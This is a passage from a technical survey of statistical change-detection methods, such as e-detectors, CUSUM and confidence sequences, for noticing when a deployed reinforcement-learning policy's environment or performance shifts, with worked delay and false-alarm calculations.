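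An e-process generalises this gambler's wealth. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, which is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far.

A single gambler who starts in the first episode will have lost almost everything by the time a late shift arrives. An e-detector of the Shiryaev–Roberts type therefore adds a new gambler with one unit of money in every episode, and M_t is their total wealth after episode t. In general, a nonnegative process M is an e-detector if

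E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that the old regime might have. In other words, the gamblers together can't expect to hold more than the money they brought in.

Suppose the alarm goes off when M first reaches 1/α. The ARL is then at least 1/α, for any α between 0 and 1. The proof is short:

1. If nothing has changed, the gambler who starts in episode j has an expected wealth of at most 1 when the alarm goes off, whatever happened before episode j.
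2. By the alarm time τ, exactly τ gamblers have started. Their expected total wealth is therefore at most E[τ], so M meets the definition.
3. At the alarm M is at least 1/α, so E[M_τ] is at least 1/α.
4. Together, these give E[τ] ≥ E[M_τ] ≥ 1/α. (If there is some chance that the alarm never goes off, E[τ] is infinite and the claim holds anyway.)

With α = 0.001, the operator can expect at least 1,000 episodes before a false alarm. This bound holds exactly, even for short run lengths, and the operator can find the threshold without simulation.

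The richest gambler's wealth is also an e-detector, and using it gives a version of CUSUM. This is why the threshold of ln 1000 used above guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. Shin and colleagues point out that this threshold can be far too cautious for CUSUM. In the extreme case where no gambler ever bets, the total wealth reaches 1,000 in episode 1,000, while the richest gambler always has one unit. An operator who knows the old distribution exactly can find a lower threshold by simulation. Otherwise, they recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version.

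A false alarm can still come early when the ARL is 1,000. Saha and Ramdas show that an e-detector's chance of raising one within the first m episodes is at most mα, which is 10% for the first 100 episodes here. The guarantee is stricter if the gamblers' starting amounts add up to at most 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm, known as the probability of false alarm (PFA), is then at most α, but the test takes longer to detect a change that happens later.

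### Bounded returns and unknown shifts

The proof only requires that the bets are not favourable in the old regime. For the bet above, the expected return per unit staked is 0.375 + 3.125f, where f is the probability of failure. This is at most 1 whenever f is at most 0.2. A's success rate can therefore vary over time, and even depend on past outcomes, as long as it never drops below 80%.

The same construction works for returns that are not just success or failure. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let X be the shortfall, 1 minus the return. If the expected shortfall in the old regime is at most m, given everything that happened before, then each unit staked can pay

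1 + λ(X/m − 1),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the money is at risk. With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.625, a failure pays 3.5 and a success pays 0.375, exactly as before. An episode with a return of 0.5 pays 1.94. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The best λ depends on the new regime: it is 0.625 for a fall to 30% but 0.25 for a fall to 60%. Since an average of e-detectors is still an e-detector, the operator can split the money between several values. If half goes on each of these two, the combined wealth is always at least half of what either bet alone would have produced, so the better bet has to reach 2,000 instead of 1,000. This delays detection of the fall to 30% by about one episode, but lets the test detect the fall to 60%, which CUSUM missed, in roughly 73 episodes. Taking the largest wealth over all values of λ instead of an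 average would generally break the guarantee, for the same reason that the GLR test needs a higher threshold.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of game results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed that the team's expected points margin was at most −1 before the change and above +1 after it, and that no margin exceeds 80 points. They required an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The mixture needed 190 values of λ. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when LeBron James returned to the team. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, raised its alarm in February 2016. The example is a good illustration, but the analysis was retrospective and covered a single series with a famous change.

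A simulation in the same paper offers a better comparison. Success rates rose from 50% to 60%, and the target ARL was 500. CUSUM used the exact new rate, while the other tests used only the range from 51% to 99%. CUSUM's worst average delay was 91 episodes and the GLR test's was 124, each with a threshold tuned by simulation. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector used the untuned threshold from the proof but still performed well, and it was faster than CUSUM when the change came late. For these independent outcomes, the broader guarantee slowed detection only a little.

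### Backward confidence sequences

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues require a correct limit on the average return in the old regime. If A's true failure rate before the shift were 22% instead of 20%, the expected return on a unit staked would be 1.06. The gamblers would then expect to get richer without any shift, and the guarantee would no longer hold. A safer limit is the 95% upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is about 24% after 900 episodes with a 20% failure rate. With that limit, the logarithm of the best gambler's wealth grows by 0.47 per episode after the shift instead of 0.58.

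Shekhar and Ramdas remove the need for a limit by using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability. A simple test builds one starting at the first episode and raises an alarm when two of its intervals do not overlap. Its PFA is at most α, but later intervals average over all episodes so far, so those from before the change dilute the evidence from those after it. The paper's bound on the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

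After every episode, the improved test also computes a second confidence sequence that starts from the latest episode and works backwards. Soon after a shift, the backward intervals are based mostly on new episodes and settle around the new mean, while the forward intervals stay around the old mean. The test raises an alarm when some forward interval does not overlap some backward interval. The average run length (ARL) is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, or 498.5 for α = 0.001.

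The main improvement is that the bound on the delay no longer grows with the time before the change. The test still needs enough old data to estimate the old mean, because it can't distinguish a shift in the second episode from no shift. It estimates the time and size of the shift, but without a guarantee for either. It can also be set to detect only harmful shifts by comparing upper limits on the past loss with lower limits on the recent loss, which suits an operator who doesn't need an alert when A improves.

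The experiments confirm the theory's prediction that the delay shrinks with the square of the shift's size, but they also suggest that the test is slow. In the trial the paper plots, the mean of a normal distribution shifted by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the test raised the alarm 464 observations later.

### Non-partitioned e-detectors

In July 2026, Saha and Ramdas extended e-detectors to cases where the operator knows neither the old mean nor the direction of the shift. Their method treats every possible unchanging regime as a separate hypothesis. When outcomes are successes or failures, each hypothesis is a constant success rate between 0 and 1. Each rate has its own set of gamblers, who place fair bets against it in both directions. The alarm goes off only when every set's total wealth is at least 1/α, so that no constant rate can explain the record.

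If the success rate is constant, one of these sets is betting against the true rate, and the usual limit applies to it. The ARL is therefore still at least 1/α, about twice the guarantee of the backward test at the same α. Under certain conditions, the delay also approaches the theoretical minimum for very long run lengths.

The test also needs the old episodes. The outcomes after A's shift are inconsistent with a constant rate of 80%, but they fit a constant rate of 30%, which only the earlier outcomes can rule out. The paper proves that no test with a low PFA can reliably detect a change that comes too early.

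Simulations tested the method on normal data with a target ARL of 1,000 and a shift after 500 observations. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method by Shekhar and Ramdas, which starts a new confidence sequence at every step and waits until the sequences have no value in common. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delays were 5.2 and 6.3.

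However, the theoretical minimum is a poor guide to the delay at realistic sample sizes. In another simulation, a success rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, with a target ARL of 100,000. The first-order formula predicts a delay of 132 observations, and a more careful calculation that allows for the limited old record predicts 245. The median delay in the simulation was 314. For A, with 900 old episodes and a target ARL of 1,000, the more careful calculation gives about 17 episodes instead of 12, and the actual delay would presumably be longer.

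### What the operator must supply, and what it costs to compute

| Test | About the old regime | About the new regime | Work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts | exact distribution | exact distribution | constant |
| Shiryaev | exact distribution | exact distribution, and how often shifts occur | constant |
| GLR | exact distribution | type of distribution | grows with the record or window |
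| Confidence-interval scan | range or tails of returns | same | grows with the record |
| Bayesian online detection | type of distribution and a prior | same, and how often shifts occur | grows with the record unless one drops unlikely run lengths |
| E-detector for bounded returns | range and a limit on the mean | smallest shift of interest | constant for a fixed mixture |
| Backward confidence sequences | range or tails of returns | same | grows with the record |
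| Non-partitioned e-detector | type of distribution or range | same | grows with the record |

Computing time is rarely the deciding factor for a single policy. If the work for each new episode grows in proportion to the length of the record, 10,000 episodes require about 50 million small updates, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Computing time matters if the operator monitors thousands of policies, tests every step rather than every episode, or uses more complex statistics. For example, when the backward test uses a kernel method to compare whole distributions, its total computation grows with the cube of the number of observations.

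For A, the mixture e-detector looks like the best default because the operator has a long record from which to set a limit on the failure rate, but no reliable idea of what the next shift will look like. If that record is short, a non-partitioned e-detector is safer but slower to react.

### Dependent returns

Most of these guarantees assume that episode outcomes are independent while nothing changes. Suppose A still fails in 20% of episodes overall, but failures cluster, with a 60% chance of failure after a failure and 10% after a success. Six failures in a row are then 243 times as likely as in the independent case. Such runs occur about once in 160 episodes, and each one causes a false alarm in CUSUM.

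E-detectors for bounded returns allow dependence between episodes, but only if the limit on the mean holds in every episode, given the past. Here the limit is 20%, and it doesn't hold after a failure, when the chance of another failure is 60%. The operator could raise the limit to 60%, but detecting the shift to a 70% failure rate would then take around 320 episodes.

Modeling the dependence is better. Saha and Ramdas give a version of the test for outcomes that each depend on the previous one. It checks whether the two transition probabilities (10% and 60% in this example) have changed, and its guarantee on false alarms holds as long as the dependence goes back only one episode. If a robot's battery level or a patient's condition carries over for longer, the operator would need a richer model, or could leave gaps between the episodes used in the test.

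### Importance-weighted returns

The operator may also want to monitor A while B is running, by reweighting B's outcomes. In the two-action task from the first section, a weighted return is 0, 0.25 or 4. CUSUM's scores for success and failure no longer apply, because the weighted return has a different distribution that also depends on B.

The e-detector for bounded returns still works if we divide the weighted returns by 4, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Their average is then 0.2 before the shift and 0.075 after it. The logarithm of the best gambler's wealth grows by only 0.076 per episode, compared with 0.58 when we run A itself, so the alarm would take about 90 episodes instead of a dozen.

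Bets on a rise in the average require only that returns are not negative. Bets on a fall also require an upper limit on returns, because otherwise a single large value could lose the gamblers more than they staked. For the ten-step episodes mentioned in the first section, that limit is more than a million. Divided by that limit, a fall from 80% to 30% becomes a change of less than one in a million, which this test could not detect in any reasonable number of episodes. The weights also have to be correct. If the operator has the wrong action probabilities for B, the average weighted return may lie outside the assumed limit even when the environment has not changed, and the guarantee on false alarms no longer applies.

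## How much delay does a low false-alarm rate cost?

Every test in the last section has a threshold, and raising it makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten delays detection by about four episodes for a large shift, such as A's fall from 80% to 30%, but can delay it by hundreds of episodes for a small one.

### Two limits on false alarms

An operator who sets a minimum average run length (ARL) accepts that a false alarm will come eventually. False alarms arrive roughly like any rare random event, so with an ARL of 1,000, A has about a 59% chance of at least one in its first 900 episodes even if nothing changes.

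A limit on the probability of false alarm (PFA) is much stricter. With a PFA of 5%, there is a 95% chance that no false alarm ever comes, however long A runs. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the ARL is then infinite. (In work on Shiryaev's test, the same term often means the chance that the alarm comes before the change, averaged over the prior. That is a weaker requirement.)

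Under an ARL bound, the delay need not depend on when the shift comes. CUSUM keeps falling back to zero while A is sound, so it is as ready to detect a shift in episode 100,000 as in episode 100. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, note that no test with a PFA bound can offer this. A short argument shows why:

1. Suppose that a test's average delay were at most 12 episodes for every possible change-point. It would then raise the alarm within 24 episodes of a shift at least half the time.
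2. The old regime can produce any sequence of 24 outcomes that the new regime can, only less often. So even without a shift, every stretch of 24 episodes has at least some fixed chance of triggering the alarm.
3. An endless record contains infinitely many such stretches, so a false alarm is certain and the PFA is 100%.

A test with a low PFA must therefore require more evidence as time passes. In the betting picture from the last section, the gamblers' starting amounts must add up to at most 1, so later gamblers get less. Saha and Ramdas (2026) suggest giving the gambler who starts in episode s an amount proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²). The gambler who starts in episode 901 then gets about a hundred-thousandth of the total and needs much longer to reach the threshold.

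The table shows roughly how long this rule and a test with an ARL bound each take to detect A's fall to 30%.

| Episodes before the shift | Delay with a PFA of 5% | Delay with an ARL of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 900 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | 12 |

The delay under the PFA bound has no limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the change time, as Shin and colleagues also note. For a shift this large, near-permanent protection from false alarms is possible with an acceptable delay.

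If A will run for a known number of episodes, a high ARL may be simpler. An e-detector with a guaranteed ARL of 200,000 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 episodes, by the bound in the last section. Its delay is about 21 episodes no matter when the shift comes.

When both regimes are unknown, a constant success rate of 30% is one of the possible unchanging regimes, and the PFA bound requires the test to raise no alarm on it at least 95% of the time. Saha and Ramdas show that, under such a bound, the test has some chance of never detecting the shift, which makes the average delay infinite. They therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of on average.

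### Worst-case delay

A test's delay depends on when the shift comes and on what happened just before it. Let ν be the first episode of the new regime and τ the episode of the alarm, so that τ − ν + 1 counts the new episodes up to and including the alarm. (Some papers count one fewer.) The two standard measures are:

- Lorden's delay: the largest value of E[(τ − ν + 1)⁺ | outcomes before ν], over all change-points ν and all possible earlier outcomes. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero.
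- Pollak's delay: the largest value of E[τ − ν + 1 | τ ≥ ν], over all change-points ν. It averages over earlier outcomes, given that no false alarm has occurred.

Pollak's delay is never larger than Lorden's, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful history. For CUSUM, that is any history that leaves the statistic W at zero. W is at zero after 59% of A's episodes, so A's worst-case delay is less than one episode longer than its average delay for a late shift.

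The choice of measure can change which test looks best. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data, with every test tuned to an ARL of 1,000. All the tests were slowest when the shift came at the first observation, and CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay. The Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts tests were faster for later shifts. An operator who has already run A for 900 episodes may reasonably care more about later shifts.

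### The information lower bound

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how strongly the new regime's outcomes count against the old one:

KL = Σ p_new(x) · ln( p_new(x) / p_old(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is the average CUSUM score after the shift. For A it is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.583.

For any test with an ARL of at least γ, the worst-case delay is at least

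(ln γ / KL) · (1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as γ grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as an evidence budget: a test needs ln γ units of evidence, and each new observation supplies KL units on average. That paper monitors language models and estimates a KL of 3.5 per token, so the limit at an ARL of 1,000 tokens would be about two tokens.

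The logarithm follows from the earlier argument about stretches of episodes. After d episodes of the new regime, the outcomes are typically about e^(KL·d) times as likely under the new regime as under the old. A test that usually raises an alarm on such outcomes will also raise one when the old regime happens to produce them, which has a probability of roughly e^(−KL·d) per stretch. False alarms therefore occur about once every e^(KL·d) episodes, and keeping them rarer than once every γ episodes requires d to be at least about ln γ / KL.

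Lorden proved the lower bound for his own measure in 1971. The CUSUM optimality results by Lorden and Moustakides in the last section use the same measure. Lai extended the bound to Pollak's measure in 1998. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both attain the bound for either measure as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes similar bounds for dependent observations and tests that attain them asymptotically.

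### The delay arithmetic

The table applies ln(ARL)/KL to drops of different sizes from 80%. The last two columns give the approximate worst-case delay of a CUSUM when both regimes are known and the threshold is tuned to the stated ARL.

| Success rate after the shift | KL | Formula, ARL 1,000 | Formula, ARL 10,000 | Tuned CUSUM, ARL 1,000 | Tuned CUSUM, ARL 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.583 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 13 |
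| 60% | 0.105 | 66 | 88 | 34 | 56 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 245 | 327 | 87 | 160 |
| 75% | 0.0074 | 936 | 1,248 | 190 | 450 |

For small shifts, KL is roughly proportional to the square of the shift's size, so halving the shift about quadruples the formula's delay. Raising the ARL tenfold adds ln 10 / KL to the delay, which is 4 episodes for the fall to 30% and 312 for the fall to 75%.

The formula is a limit for very large ARLs, and for small shifts an ARL of 1,000 is far too small. A test that ignores the data and raises the alarm in each episode with probability 1/1,000 has an ARL and an average delay of 1,000 episodes. The formula's delay of 936 episodes is barely shorter, whereas a tuned CUSUM takes about 190.

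CUSUM does better than the formula because, with such a small shift, each outcome moves W only slightly, so W takes a long time to reach even a low threshold by chance. A threshold of about 2.2, rather than ln 1000 = 6.91, is enough for an ARL of 1,000. Using 6.91 would give an ARL of about 160,000 and a delay of about 820 episodes. For the fall to 30%, the same threshold gives an ARL of about 5,200 and a delay of 12 episodes.

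The formula is more reliable for estimating the delay added by raising an ARL that is already high. Wang and Xie explain that CUSUM's ARL grows exponentially with its threshold, while its delay grows linearly. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, and the slope matched 1/KL.

Small shifts are slow to detect but also do less damage per episode. A loses about 4.5 successes relative to its old success rate before a tuned CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000 detects the fall to 30%. Detecting the fall to 75% takes about 20 times longer, but the loss only roughly doubles, to about 10 successes. A still beats B at 75%, so the operator has no reason to switch. A small shift matters for safety only when A's margin over the trusted policy is narrow.

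This comparison assumes that every episode of delay does the same harm. If the damage compounds, as it might when a fault spreads through a power grid, a longer delay is disproportionately harmful. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's modified CUSUM for this case, which adds a constant, ln β, to every score, where each further episode does β times as much harm as the one before.

### A bound for finite samples

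Shin and colleagues give an upper bound on the delay that holds for any ARL, not just in the limit. Suppose that the returns after the shift are independent with a fixed distribution, and that the threshold is 1/α. Let D and V be the mean and variance of the logarithm of what one unit staked pays in an episode after the shift. If D is positive, the worst-case delay is at most

ln(1/α)/D + V/D² + 1.

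For the best bet on A's fall to 30%, D equals the KL of 0.583 and V is 1.05. With α = 0.001, the bound is 11.9 + 3.1 + 1, or about 16 episodes. For the fall to 75%, the bound is 936 + 285 + 1 = 1,222 episodes. Both bounds are higher than CUSUM's actual delays at that threshold, 12 and 820 episodes, but the operator can compute the bounds without simulation.

### Unknown regimes and short histories

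The bound above assumes that the operator knows which bet is best. Suppose instead that the new success rate could be anywhere between 10% and 70%. If the operator splits the money over a range of bets, as in the last section, Shin and colleagues' formula replaces ln(1/α) = 6.9 with about 11.7. The guaranteed delay for the fall to 30% then rises modestly, from 16 episodes to 24, and the operator doesn't have to guess the new rate.

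Uncertainty about the old regime can lengthen the delay further. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a lower bound for the case where the operator knows only a set of possible old regimes. The relevant KL divergence is then the one from the new regime to the closest member of that set, because the test must not raise false alarms under any regime in the set.

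With a short history, the set is large and its closest member is close. Suppose that A has failed in 20% of its episodes so far, and the operator again uses Hoeffding's 95% upper bound as the limit on the old failure rate:

| Old episodes | Upper bound on the old failure rate | KL | Formula delay, ARL 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 24% | 0.47 | 15 |
| 50 | 37% | 0.22 | 31 |
| 20 | 47% | 0.10 | 66 |

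Detecting the same fall to 30% takes more than four times as long with 20 old episodes as with 900. A newly deployed policy, or one that has just passed re-certification, is therefore the hardest to monitor.

### Watching many streams at once

An operator may run hundreds of policies, or one policy at hundreds of sites. If 1,000 policies each have a separate test with an ARL of 1,000, there will be about one false alarm per round of episodes. Reducing this to one per 1,000 rounds requires an ARL of a million for each policy. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so the formula's delay for a fall to 30% only doubles, from 12 episodes to 24.

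When a single event may affect several streams and the operator doesn't know which, one solution is to run a CUSUM for every possible set of affected streams. Each set gets a weight p, with the weights summing to 1, and the threshold for its CUSUM rises by ln(1/p). If exactly one of 1,000 streams will change, equal weights add ln 1000 to the threshold, which again doubles the delay to 24. If any set of streams could change, there are 2^K sets for K streams, far too many to test separately when K is large. A method that needs less computation adds up the individual streams' CUSUM statistics and raises the alarm when the total is high. It also works well when the change reaches different streams at different times.

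Pooling many streams can also speed up detection of a small shift, provided the shift is widespread. Suppose 100 copies of A all fall from 80% to 75% in the same episode, and their outcomes are independent. Their KLs add up to 0.74, and the formula gives a delay of about 9 rounds, compared with 936 for a single copy.

That figure assumes that the operator knows the size of the fall. If each of the K streams may change by a different unknown amount, Halme and Koivunen report that the evidence required rises from ln γ to about

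ln γ + (K/2) · ln ln γ.

With 100 streams and an ARL of 1,000, the first term is 6.9 and the second is 97, so most of the delay comes from not knowing what the change looks like. In a comparison of six methods on 100 streams of normal data, no method was best throughout. Methods designed for sparse changes did best when one stream changed, and a method that pools information across streams became more competitive as more streams changed.

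Sometimes the operator can observe only one stream at a time. A simple rule is to watch one stream until its CUSUM raises the alarm, and to move on to the next stream if the CUSUM returns to zero first.

An operator with many streams may care more about what share of alarms are false than about how often false alarms occur. The expected share is the false discovery rate. If a procedure keeps this rate below α at all times and for every possible set of change-points, then the chance of any alarm in any stream is at most α when nothing ever changes. This bounds the PFA of the whole system, so late shifts again take longer to detect. Halme and Koivunen describe a newer criterion that lets the permitted rate grow with time to avoid this.

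### Heavy-tailed returns

Importance-weighted returns are mostly small, but occasional huge values make a shift in the average hard to detect. A test that relies on the average has a delay of roughly 2σ² · ln γ / Δ², where Δ is the change in the average and σ² is the variance. This is the information formula for normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for heavy-tailed data.

In the two-action task, where A prefers y and B prefers x, the average squared weight is 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25 for one choice and 3.25¹⁰, or about 130,000, for ten. If an episode of ten choices still ends in success or failure, and success is roughly independent of the weights, detecting a fall in A's success rate from 80% to 30% through B's record would take several million episodes. Raising the ARL from 1,000 to 10,000 would require a third more episodes, a small increase compared with the effect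 of the weights' variance.

Shin and colleagues note that e-detectors can also work for returns with only a finite variance, but their explicit delay bounds cover only distributions with lighter tails. Capping the weights at, say, 20 reduces the variance but biases the estimate of A's return. A test for change can tolerate this bias if it stays constant while the environment does. But capping may remove the episodes that would show A failing, so that the capped average hardly moves when A's true success rate falls.

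## What should the test watch, and can the policy in use hide a shift?

The tests so far mostly monitor policy A's returns. That is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 30%, but other shifts undermine A's certification without changing its returns. The operator could also monitor how the environment responds to each action, how valuable the best available actions are, or how A compares with the trusted policy B. Whichever signal the operator chooses, the data come from the policy in use, so the operator gets no evidence about actions that policy never takes.

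### What each signal can detect

In the two-action task from the first section, action x initially succeeds 40% of the time and action y 90%. Policy A chooses x in 20% of episodes, and policy B chooses it in 80%. The table shows three possible shifts in this task and roughly how many episodes it takes to detect them with each signal while A is running. The delays use the formula from the last section with an average run length (ARL) of 1,000, and assume a test tuned to the shift.

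| New success rates of x and y | A's success rate | B's success rate | Delay: A's returns | Delay: A's actions and returns | Delay: A's return minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% and 23% | 80% → 30% | 50% → 50% | 12 | 7 | 270 |
| 20% and 95% | 80% → 80% | 50% → 35% | never | 218 | never |
| 96% and 76% | 80% → 80% | 50% → 92% | never | 33 | 1,800 |

The first row is the familiar shift. Recording which action A took, as well as whether it succeeded, shortens the delay from 12 episodes to 7, because most of the change is in y. In the other two rows, the changes in x and y cancel out for A, so its returns have the same distribution as before and no test of those returns can detect either shift. But after the second shift, B is a much worse fallback than the operator believes. After the third, B is better than A, so A no longer meets the condition that the safety test checked.

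The last column monitors the certified quantity, the difference between the two policies' expected returns. Importance weighting makes it possible to estimate this difference without running B. A success with x counts as 1 for A and 4 for B, a difference of −3, and a success with y counts as 1 for A and 0.25 for B, a difference of 0.75. A failure counts as 0 for both. These differences average 0.30 before the shift, −0.20 after the first shift in the table and −0.12 after the third, and an e-detector can test whether the average has fallen below zero. This signal raises an alarm only when A has become worse than B, which is what the operator most wants to know. But the weights make it very noisy. It also correctly raises no alarm after the second shift, in which A is still the better policy but the fallback has deteriorated.

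In tasks with many steps, the equivalent of "actions and returns" is the record of transitions: each state, the action taken and the state that followed. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) recommends this signal unless only the rewards change, because transitions carry more information. But the operator must then model how the environment responds, which is difficult when the state has many dimensions, and many changes in transitions are harmless.

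The test must also account for the action. Li, Shi and colleagues warn in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a method which monitors only the overall distribution of states and rewards may detect a change of policy instead of a change in the environment. For example, if the operator switched from A to B, the success rate would drop from 80% to 50% even though x and y worked as before.

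### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for monitoring performance alone. They study classifiers, such as ones that recognise handwritten digits, but the argument also applies to policies. Real-world data change constantly, and most changes barely affect a deployed model's performance. If every change triggers an alarm, people waste time and money on retraining. An alarm should therefore go off only when a loss chosen by the user has risen by more than a tolerance ε.

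Their test compares two confidence bounds. Before deployment, the user computes an upper bound U on the model's expected loss, from labelled data that played no part in training. After deployment, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound L on the average loss so far, which the user updates with each new result. The alarm goes off when

L > U + ε.

If U and L each have an error probability of δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The loss must be bounded, but the test needs no other assumption about its distribution. With a suitable confidence sequence, the new data can keep drifting, as long as the observations are independent.

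Because L concerns the average since deployment, the basic test reacts slowly to a shift that comes late, as A's pooled success rate did in the first section. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a second version that starts a new copy of the test at every observation and raises the alarm when any copy does. This version's ARL is at least 1/δ.

They tried the basic test on a neural network trained on clean images of digits, with a tolerance of 10%. In 50 runs for each type of corruption, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest corruption to a person. Motion blur and zigzag lines across the image did not consistently cause harm. In a second experiment, a model listed several possible labels for each photograph and was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, only the heaviest of three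 levels of fog was consistently harmful. A detector for any change could correctly have raised an alarm for all of these corruptions.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also examined conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that all data come from one unchanging distribution. The martingales behaved similarly under a harmless slow drift and one that greatly reduced accuracy. Their evidence for a shift can also shrink as the new conditions become normal, a problem that comparison with a fixed benchmark avoids.

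A test that tolerates small falls takes longer to detect larger ones. The table shows how long an e-detector for bounded returns would take to detect A's fall to 30% if the operator wants no alarm for falls up to a given size.

| Tolerated fall | Lowest acceptable success rate | Approximate delay, ARL 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 12 |
| 5 points | 75% | 15 |
| 10 points | 70% | 20 |
| 20 points | 60% | 38 |
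| 30 points | 50% | 84 |

In the last row, the alarm goes off only if A has become worse than B, assuming B still succeeds in 50% of episodes. This avoids unnecessary switches to B, but takes seven times as long as a test with no tolerance. A tolerance of 10 points seems a better compromise here, since it ignores small declines and adds only about eight episodes.

Ignoring benign shifts makes sense when the only decision is whether to keep a model in use. A safety-checked learner must also decide which policy to fall back to and whether an untried candidate is safe, and these decisions depend on more than how well the current policy performs. Suppose the learner has a record of 900 episodes under A, and x's success rate then falls to 20% while y's rises to 95%. The shift does not harm A, so a test of A's returns raises no alarm. But if the learner later uses the old record to certify a candidate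 that mostly chooses x, it will estimate x's success rate at about 40%, twice the true value.

One solution is to run two tests and respond differently to each. If A's returns trigger an alarm, the operator reconsiders using A. If the transitions trigger one, the operator keeps A in place but checks B, and the learner stops pooling old and new data. The two tests must share the limit on false alarms, or the operator has to accept more false alarms in total.

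### Falling rewards within an episode

A test of returns can only run after each episode ends, and summing the rewards discards information about their timing. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that uses the individual rewards. They assume that the policy is fixed and that episodes are independent as long as the environment doesn't change. Within an episode, rewards can depend on each other in any way, and their distribution can differ from step to step.

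From a reference record, the operator estimates the average reward at each of the T steps and the T × T covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the rewards vary together. The test statistic for an episode with rewards X is the weighted sum

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X,

where 1ᵀ is a row of T ones. A low s indicates deterioration. If the rewards are jointly normal and all their averages fall by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm probability is more likely to detect the fall. Without normality, the test is still at least as powerful as one based on the plain average when the number of episodes is large.

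For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards with variances 1 and 100, and a fault lowers each average by 1. The total falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10, so it falls by about 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted test multiplies the first reward by 1 and the noisier second reward by 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so it falls by about one standard deviation. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall measured in standard deviations, so the weighted test needs about 25 times fewer episodes.

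Some faults affect some steps more than others. Greenberg and Mannor therefore add a test variant for drops in reward confined to an unknown subset of steps, and a mixed test that runs this variant alongside two standard tests.

Standard formulas for false alarms don't apply to such dependent rewards, so they set the threshold by simulation:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference record and join them into an artificial run in which nothing has changed.
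2. Apply every planned test at every planned time, including times in the middle of an episode. Note the smallest p-value, which is the strongest apparent evidence of deterioration in that run.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial runs have a p-value below it.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence within episodes but breaks any dependence between them. If failures cluster because a battery stays low from one episode to the next, the threshold will be too easy to cross. Greenberg and Mannor allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, which corresponds to an ARL of roughly 600 or 1,000 episodes.

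The experiments used trained agents on three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, running as a two-dimensional cheetah and walking as a humanoid. The false-alarm rates were close to 5%. When the penalty for control effort increased, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test of the plain average failed to detect it in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. In some cheetah scenarios, standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because these tests gave too much weight to the noisy later steps.

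However, the weighted sum no longer measures the return. With a shorter pendulum, rewards fell at a few heavily weighted steps while the average reward rose, and the test raised an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor see this as an advantage, since the test can reveal a small change before it causes damage. By Podkopaev and Ramdas's standard, it is a false alarm about a benign shift. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted test missed the change. The mixed test worked in all the scenarios and was never far behind its best component, so it is the safer choice when the operator doesn't know what kind of fault to expect.

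### Has the value of the best actions changed?

Li and colleagues instead monitor the optimal Q-function. For each state and action, this function gives the expected discounted return if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In the two-action task, its values are 0.4 for x and 0.9 for y. The best policy chooses the action with the highest value in each state.

Li and colleagues prove a chain of implications for environments with finitely many states and actions. If transitions and rewards stay the same over time, so does the Q-function of every fixed policy. If all of these Q-functions stay the same, so does the optimal Q-function, and therefore the optimal policy. The reverse implications do not all hold. For example, if the success rate of action y fell from 90% to 80%, the optimal Q-function would change but y would still be the best action. Li and colleagues test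 the optimal Q-function because testing every policy is infeasible and the distribution of the estimated optimal policy is hard to work out.

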